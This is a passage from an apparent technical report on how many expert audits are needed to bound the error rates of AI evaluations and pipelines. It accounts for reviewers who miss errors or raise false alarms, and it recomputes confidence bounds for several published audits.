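If the expert notices only a share q of the wrong answers, a proof needs about 1/q times as many audits. When q is 0.8, a *t* of 5% requires 74 whole-tree audits instead of 59. An evaluator who stayed with 59 would pass a system with a 5% error rate about 9% of the time instead of 5%, and 59 clean audits would support a bound of 6.2%. The joint plan would increase from 102 audits to 128, and its time from 51.5 to 64.5 hours.

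Published measurements suggest that 0.8 is optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several from medicine. In a study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). They caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions. Twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words, which are easier to notice because the sentence reads wrongly.

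This is what such catch rates would do to the clean-sample plan in the running example:

| Expert | Errors caught | Root audits | Hours for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never misses an error | 100% | 60 | 51.5 |
| Assumed above | 80% | 75 | 64.5 |
| Radiologists, missing words (average) | 61.8% | 97 | 84 |
| Clinicians, omissions, with the source | 50.4% | 119 | 102 |
| Physicians, AI replies to patients | about 30% | 200 | 172 |

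Reviewers sometimes do better. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. This was a single, conspicuous error, so we can infer little from it about how well reviewers catch less obvious ones.

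These documents were also short. Reviewers may well miss more in a 13-hour document, in which case whole-tree audits need the larger correction.

### False alarms

An expert can also reject a right answer. These false alarms only make it harder for a system to pass, so they don't weaken the guarantee, but they make good systems fail more often. If the expert rejects a share f = 1% of right answers, even a perfect system would fail the 74-audit plan more than half the time. The system in the running example would pass the 128-audit plan 6% of the time, compared with 23% without false alarms.

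Catching more errors usually means raising more false alarms. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experienced teachers scored 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The teachers rated how much they agreed with each AI score, and they agreed less with an altered score than with a sound one in 77% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

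In the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, an expert with this ability catches about 41% of the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate, but only about 10% at a 1% rate. Neither rate is good enough for a clean-sample audit, because almost every system would fail at the 10% rate, and the 1% rate would require ten times as many audits. The experts had seen the AI's reasons, so unassisted experts might do better or worse.

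### Correcting an estimate for the expert's mistakes

An evaluator who only wants to estimate the error rate can correct for both kinds of mistake. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives the correction, which in terms of errors is

true error rate = (share the expert marks wrong − f) / (q − f).

With a q of 0.8 and an f of 1%, the formula turns an observed 2.6% at the roots back into the true 2%.

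The correction makes the estimate less precise because it divides the sampling error by q − f, here 0.79. To reach the same precision as with a perfect expert, the evaluator needs about twice as many root audits. The evaluator also has to measure q and f on answers already known to be right or wrong. Estimating f from 100 right answers would by itself add a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, which more audits of the system can't reduce and which exceeds the total error the 429-audit plan allows.

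If the evaluator knows nothing about q and f, one label per answer can't determine the true error rate. The evaluator then needs repeated labels or adjudication, in which someone settles disputed cases.

### Adjudication and second reviews

Experts reject few answers, so adjudicating those rejections is a good way to correct false alarms. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study of AI models that extracted quality measures from hospital records. Nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human reviewers were human errors. Counting every disagreement as an AI error would have almost doubled the AI's measured error rate.

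Suppose a second expert rechecks every rejected answer and confirms 90% of the real errors and 10% of the false alarms. The combined catch rate falls from 0.8 to 0.72, so the sample has to grow a little, but the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

| Expert in the joint plan | Audits | Hours | Chance that the example system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 102 | 51.5 | 23% |
| Misses one error in five | 128 | 64.5 | 23% |
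| Also rejects 1% of right answers | 128 | 64.5 | 6% |
| The same, with adjudication | 143 | 74 | 20% |

The adjudicator needs less than two of the 74 hours. The adjudicator's figures are illustrative, and real adjudicators may be worse. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians were asked whether an automated judge's warnings were genuine, and their agreement coefficient was 0.24, where 1 means full agreement. The evaluator should therefore write down what counts as an error before the audit begins, and the adjudicator should not know which expert rejected the answer.

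Having two experts check every node uses their time much less efficiently than having one. Two independent experts who each catch 80% of errors together catch 96%, so the evaluator needs 63 roots instead of 75. But each root then takes two audits, or 126 in total. When experts are independent and q is known, checking a new node always contributes more to a proof than rechecking an old one.

A second reviewer is more useful when some errors escape one kind of reviewer completely. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. In all seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Neither a larger sample nor more reviewers of the same kind would have revealed them. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also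 add up when an evaluator pools reviewers.

### How long to spend on each node

An expert can catch more errors by spending longer on each node, but then has time for fewer nodes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this trade-off for an AI reviewer that could look up a limited number of facts in each draft. The reviewer caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each setting was tested on only 25 drafts, and according to the paper, the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

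If people followed the same pattern, the best number of lookups per node would depend on how long it takes to open a node. The time needed for a proof is proportional to the minutes per node divided by the catch rate. At 3 minutes per lookup, the time the researchers assigned to the AI reviewer, and with no opening time, this ratio is 3/0.32, or about 9 minutes, for one lookup per node and 27 minutes for nine. Quick checks of many nodes are then better. If opening a node takes 20 minutes, the ratios are 72 and 47 minutes, so thorough checks of fewer nodes are better. The two approaches take equal time when opening a node takes about 8 minutes.

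Quick checks are also riskier, because the proof then depends heavily on an accurate value for the catch rate.

### Measuring the catch rate

An evaluator can estimate q by planting errors among the nodes and counting how many the expert finds. If the expert finds 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could be much lower. The 5% risk has to cover both this measurement and the audit. If the evaluator splits it evenly between them, the lower bound on q is 56%, and the proof needs 131 root audits instead of 60. The whole plan takes about 112 hours.

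With 80 of 100 planted errors found, the lower bound rises to 71% and the plan takes about 89 hours. But if all the planted errors are at the root, checking 100 of them takes 75 hours, compared with 15 for the first 20, so the larger test takes more time than it saves in a single audit. It is worthwhile if the same experts will audit many systems.

This method assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. *EduPanel* kept only planted errors that an expert could verify from the video, which probably made them easier to find than ordinary mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect the difference to grow as AI systems take on tasks that are harder to check. AI errors may not resemble human errors, and reviewers may have to hurry through large quantities of AI work. An evaluator can reduce the difference by planting real mistakes that earlier audits found in the same system, although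 these exclude the mistakes that every expert missed.

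## Sampled expert audits in practice

Most published expert audits check AI pipelines that sort records or grade answers, and few involve anything like an evaluation tree. They still show how evaluators choose samples and how often evaluators claim more than their samples support.

### An audit with an acceptance number

*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) examines 7,509 public bug and security reports for one type of fault in the software that compiles and runs AI models. Two AI reviews judged whether each report described such a fault, and a third settled disagreements. The AI excluded 6,729 reports. Each exclusion combines several AI judgements, so checking it against the original evidence is a small version of a whole-tree audit.

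The team tested whether at most 5% of the exclusions were wrong. They drew a simple random sample of 600 and would pass the filter if no more than 21 were wrong. A filter with a 3% error rate would pass about 81% of the time. Two people reviewed all 600 reports without seeing the AI's decisions or each other's, then resolved their differences. They found four wrong exclusions, so the filter passed. The exact hypergeometric lower bound on the share of correct exclusions is 98.53% at 95% confidence.

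This is acceptance sampling as the theory prescribes. The sample was larger than the 5% target required, since a filter this good would pass a plan with 208 audits and up to five allowed errors more than 99% of the time. But 5% was a lenient target. If 5% of the exclusions had been wrong, the AI would have missed 336 faults, more than the 264 that human review found among the reports it kept. At the observed rate it missed about 45, so it caught about 85% of the faults, with a 95% interval of 70% to 95%. When an evaluator is looking for something rare, it can miss a large share of the cases even if few of its exclusions are wrong.

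### An audit that declined to state a bound

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. An AI model checked each task's materials twice for inconsistencies, and experts settled the 107 of 1,507 tasks on which the two rounds disagreed. Because two runs of one model can agree on a wrong label, reviewers also assessed 90 of the other 1,400 tasks without seeing the model's labels.

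| Label from the AI | Tasks | Checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Fixed version still has a matching defect | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Description and patch both point to another defect | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Patch unrelated to the defect | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Two errors in 90 is an error rate of 2.2%, but both came from a category that the reviewers had oversampled. Weighting each category by its size gives 0.85%. Ding and Wu declined to call this an upper bound, because the categories with no observed errors may still contain errors.

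They were right to be careful, because zero errors in a sample of 40 is consistent with an error rate of up to 7.2% at 95% confidence (they give 7.5%, from the rule of three). At that rate, the AI would have missed inconsistencies in 82 tasks in the largest category, raising the share of faulty tasks in the benchmark from 22.4% to about 28%. The Fay–Feuer formula, applied to all five categories, gives an upper bound of about 7% on the error rate for the 1,400 labels, eight times the weighted estimate.

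A sample in proportion to category size would have put 73 of the 90 checks in the largest category, and if it had found one error, it would have supported a bound of about 5%. But the oversampling helped explain the AI's mistakes. In one, the AI had judged a task by its patch and overlooked a later repair that the fixed program already contained. In the other, it had read the task description too broadly.

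### What other samples support

Several audits of AI decisions report enough detail to recompute a bound. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, rechecked a tenth of the papers that an AI filter had excluded. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on waste heat in cities, grouped an AI's rejections by the AI's confidence and sampled each group. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) had experts check claims that an automatic verifier had accepted in AI answers, including some that an AI judge disputed. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), on an AI platform for brain imaging, rechecked a fifth of the marks its AI judges gave.

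| Audit | Checked | Errors | Estimated error rate | Upper bound (one-sided, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *TensorBound* | 600 of 6,729 | 4 | 0.67% | 1.5% |
| *LLM-Based Test Oracles* | 207 of 2,067 | 1 | 0.48% | 2.3% |
| *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, high-confidence rejections | 90 | 0 | 0% | 3.3% |
| *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* | 272 (a fifth) | 11 | 4.0% | 6.6% |
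| Ding and Wu | 90 of 1,400 | 2 | 0.85% (weighted) | 7% |
| *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* | 100 of 14,274 | 5 | 3.2% (weighted) | 8% |

The estimated rates don't predict the bounds well. The test-oracle review and the CyberGym audit have similar estimates, but the CyberGym audit's bound is three times as high.

The cardiology study reported a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7% from bootstrapping (drawing new samples repeatedly from the observed one). This interval was probably too narrow for a sample with five errors. Its upper end is below the one-sided bound of 8% from the Fay–Feuer formula, whereas the upper end of a two-sided interval should normally be above a one-sided bound at the same confidence. The study's most useful result may be that judge-disputed claims were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Disputed claims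 are a good place to look for errors, but the published rates imply that they were only about 4% of accepted claims, so most of the wrong claims were undisputed.

### Common faults

Checking a fixed percentage is the easiest plan to explain, but the bound depends on the number of audits. If experts check 10% of the decisions and find no errors, the bound on the error rate is about 6% for 500 decisions and 0.06% for 50,000. In the brain-imaging audit, the 20% rule gave one benchmark 245 checks and two others 12 and 15. The judges made no errors in the checked decisions on the two smaller benchmarks, but 12 checks without an error are compatible with an error rate of about one in five.

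Some evaluators sample equally from each type of verdict but don't reweight the results. *LLMpedia* (2026), an encyclopedia written by an AI model, had an expert check 99 verdicts by an AI judge: 33 claims marked as supported, 33 as refuted and 33 with insufficient evidence. Only about 1% of claims in the whole encyclopedia were refuted, so the unweighted share of verdicts that the expert accepts would give refuted claims about 30 times their real weight. The expert also saw each verdict, so they did not judge the claims unassisted.

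Reviewing many items does not make up for choosing them non-randomly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by May 22, 2026, and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Anthropic accurately defines its "true positive rate" as a share of the findings that people reviewed. If the 1,900 were a random sample, we could say with 95% confidence that at least 89.7% of all candidates are real. If not, the results alone show only that the share is between 7.5% and 99.2%.

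Agreement between AI systems can also be mistaken for accuracy. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, used two AI judges and had three people label 1,000 responses. The judges matched the human majority on 90.8% and 91.5% of the cases they could mark, but matched each other 96.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed at most about 84% of the time, so either the judges share mistakes or some of the human labels are wrong. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a second model confirmed all 40 rechecked labels, which the paper calls agreement rather than verification. It notes that 40 clean checks give an upper bound of about 7% on the error rate, which is far too loose for the 0.5% error rate it was concerned with.

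Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, had two people label 200 failed runs of AI agents by type of failure, then used a calibrated AI judge to label 6,028. The judge's agreement coefficient with the human labels was 0.51. This indicates that the labels are rough, but converting it into an error rate requires knowing how common each type of failure is.

A small check can still be worthwhile if its purpose is clear. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked ten runs for each of three AI judges, with the stated aim of detecting serious miscalibration rather than bounding the error rate. Ten checks that found no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of 26%.

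### Audits of evaluations with several levels

No published recursive evaluation seems to have audited a separate sample from each level and reported a confidence bound on the final verdict. The closest case is *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web. It grades each answer with a tree of checks that has 34 leaves on average and up to 603 nodes in six layers. An AI judge marks each leaf as pass or fail, and fixed rules combine the marks. Combining the marks this way adds no local error, so an audit needs to cover only the leaves and the way the tree divides the task.

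A human evaluator approved the trees for 15 randomly chosen tasks, then marked 720 leaves across two answers per task and disagreed with the judge on 35 of them. One of the judge's developers reviewed the disagreements with the evaluator, and they attributed 27 to the evaluator, one to conflicting web pages and seven to the judge. The paper therefore reports that the judge was right on 99.03% of the leaves.

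The 720 leaves came from only 15 tasks, so errors within a task may be correlated. With an illustrative correlation of 0.05, the leaves are equivalent to about 215 independent checks, and the seven errors support an upper bound of about 3%, compared with 1.8% if the leaves were independent. The review of disagreements could also only lower the measured error rate, because nobody rechecked leaves on which the evaluator and the judge agreed.

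The final verdict is much less certain than the leaf verdicts. An answer counts as a full success only if every leaf passes, so one leaf wrongly marked as failed rejects a perfect answer. If all the judge's errors were of this kind and independent, a 1% error rate over 34 leaves would reject about 28% of perfect answers. Even with 15 trees approved, up to 18% of trees could divide their task badly. A whole-tree audit of the 30 answers would have measured the final verdict's error directly.

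Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, carried the errors of each stage through to the final result. Their five-stage AI pipeline searched published papers for data covered by privacy law. From a human audit of 1,000 records, they estimated the precision of the stages at 0.94, 0.92, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.79. The product is 0.415, so they reduced the pipeline's count of regulated items from 2,329 to 967.

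They describe this correction as conservative, but it is a point estimate that depends on how the errors overlap. The multiplication is exact only if each precision refers to items that were right at every earlier stage. If the five figures applied to the same items, the share right at every stage could be anywhere from 21%, if no item has more than one error, to 76%, if the errors overlap as much as possible. An error at one stage may also be harmless, since a paper assigned to the wrong industry can still contain regulated data. Multiplying the precisions assumes that every error makes the final result wrong, which is the same as setting every influence to 1.

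*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) was more cautious. Its author sampled papers separately from the final collection and from three groups that an AI pipeline had set aside, and described the counts as "not pooled estimates of population error".

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the top level deserves the most attention. Kosmos is an AI system that analyses data, reads papers and combines the results into scientific reports. Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. They accepted 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two sources. These figures can't support a bound, because the percentages imply that only 19 statements combined the two sources, and the team chose the reports as representative instead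 of drawing them at random. The pattern still matches the running example, where error rates rise towards the root.

*DepthBenchCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied nested sampling in tests of AI-written programs for mechanical designs, with several programs per task and 16 possible edits per program. Intervals that treated the programs as independent contained the true failure rate 91.8% of the time, compared with 95.3% for intervals that allowed for programs sharing a task. Checking 16 edits per program instead of four, on the same budget, cut the number of programs for one system from 184 to 48 and raised the squared error of the estimate by 69%. For another system, whose results varied more from edit to edit, the same change lowered the squared error by 58%. Finding out in advance which kind of system was being tested took two to almost six times the budget of the evaluation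 itself.

Two experts also checked a stratified sample of 800 of that study's automatic verdicts, and the researchers weighted each verdict according to its probability of selection. The automatic judge understated the failure rate by 2.0 and 3.7 percentage points for two of the five systems. An error of that size would use up much of a 5% tolerance.

### What field reports cannot show

Nobody knows the true error rate in a real audit, so a false bound can go unnoticed. Published results may also be better than audit results overall, because a team whose first audit fails can repair its system and publish only the second.

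A later check occasionally finds errors that a sampled audit missed. The urban heat researchers sampled 60 of the AI's medium-confidence rejections. Nine looked possibly relevant, but the full texts showed that none was. The researchers then reviewed all the remaining medium-confidence rejections anyway and found 12 relevant papers. This did not contradict the sample, because finding no errors in 60 checks is consistent with an error rate of up to 4.9%. But if the researchers had taken the sample as proof of no errors, they would have lost those papers.

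Experts' own mistakes are harder to detect. In the TensorBound audit, the two reviewers agreed on 592 of 600 reports before discussing them, so they applied the rules consistently, but both may have missed the same errors. If they caught 80% of errors, the upper bound would rise from 1.5% to about 1.8%. Outsiders cannot repeat the review because the public release omits the list of sampled reports and the individual decisions. Ding and Wu published the random seed and sorting rule for their sample, and the test-oracle review released its sampled papers with the decision on each.

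Careful expert reviewers missed errors in at least 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks and discarded 68.3% of them, and that the 500 came from the rest. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.
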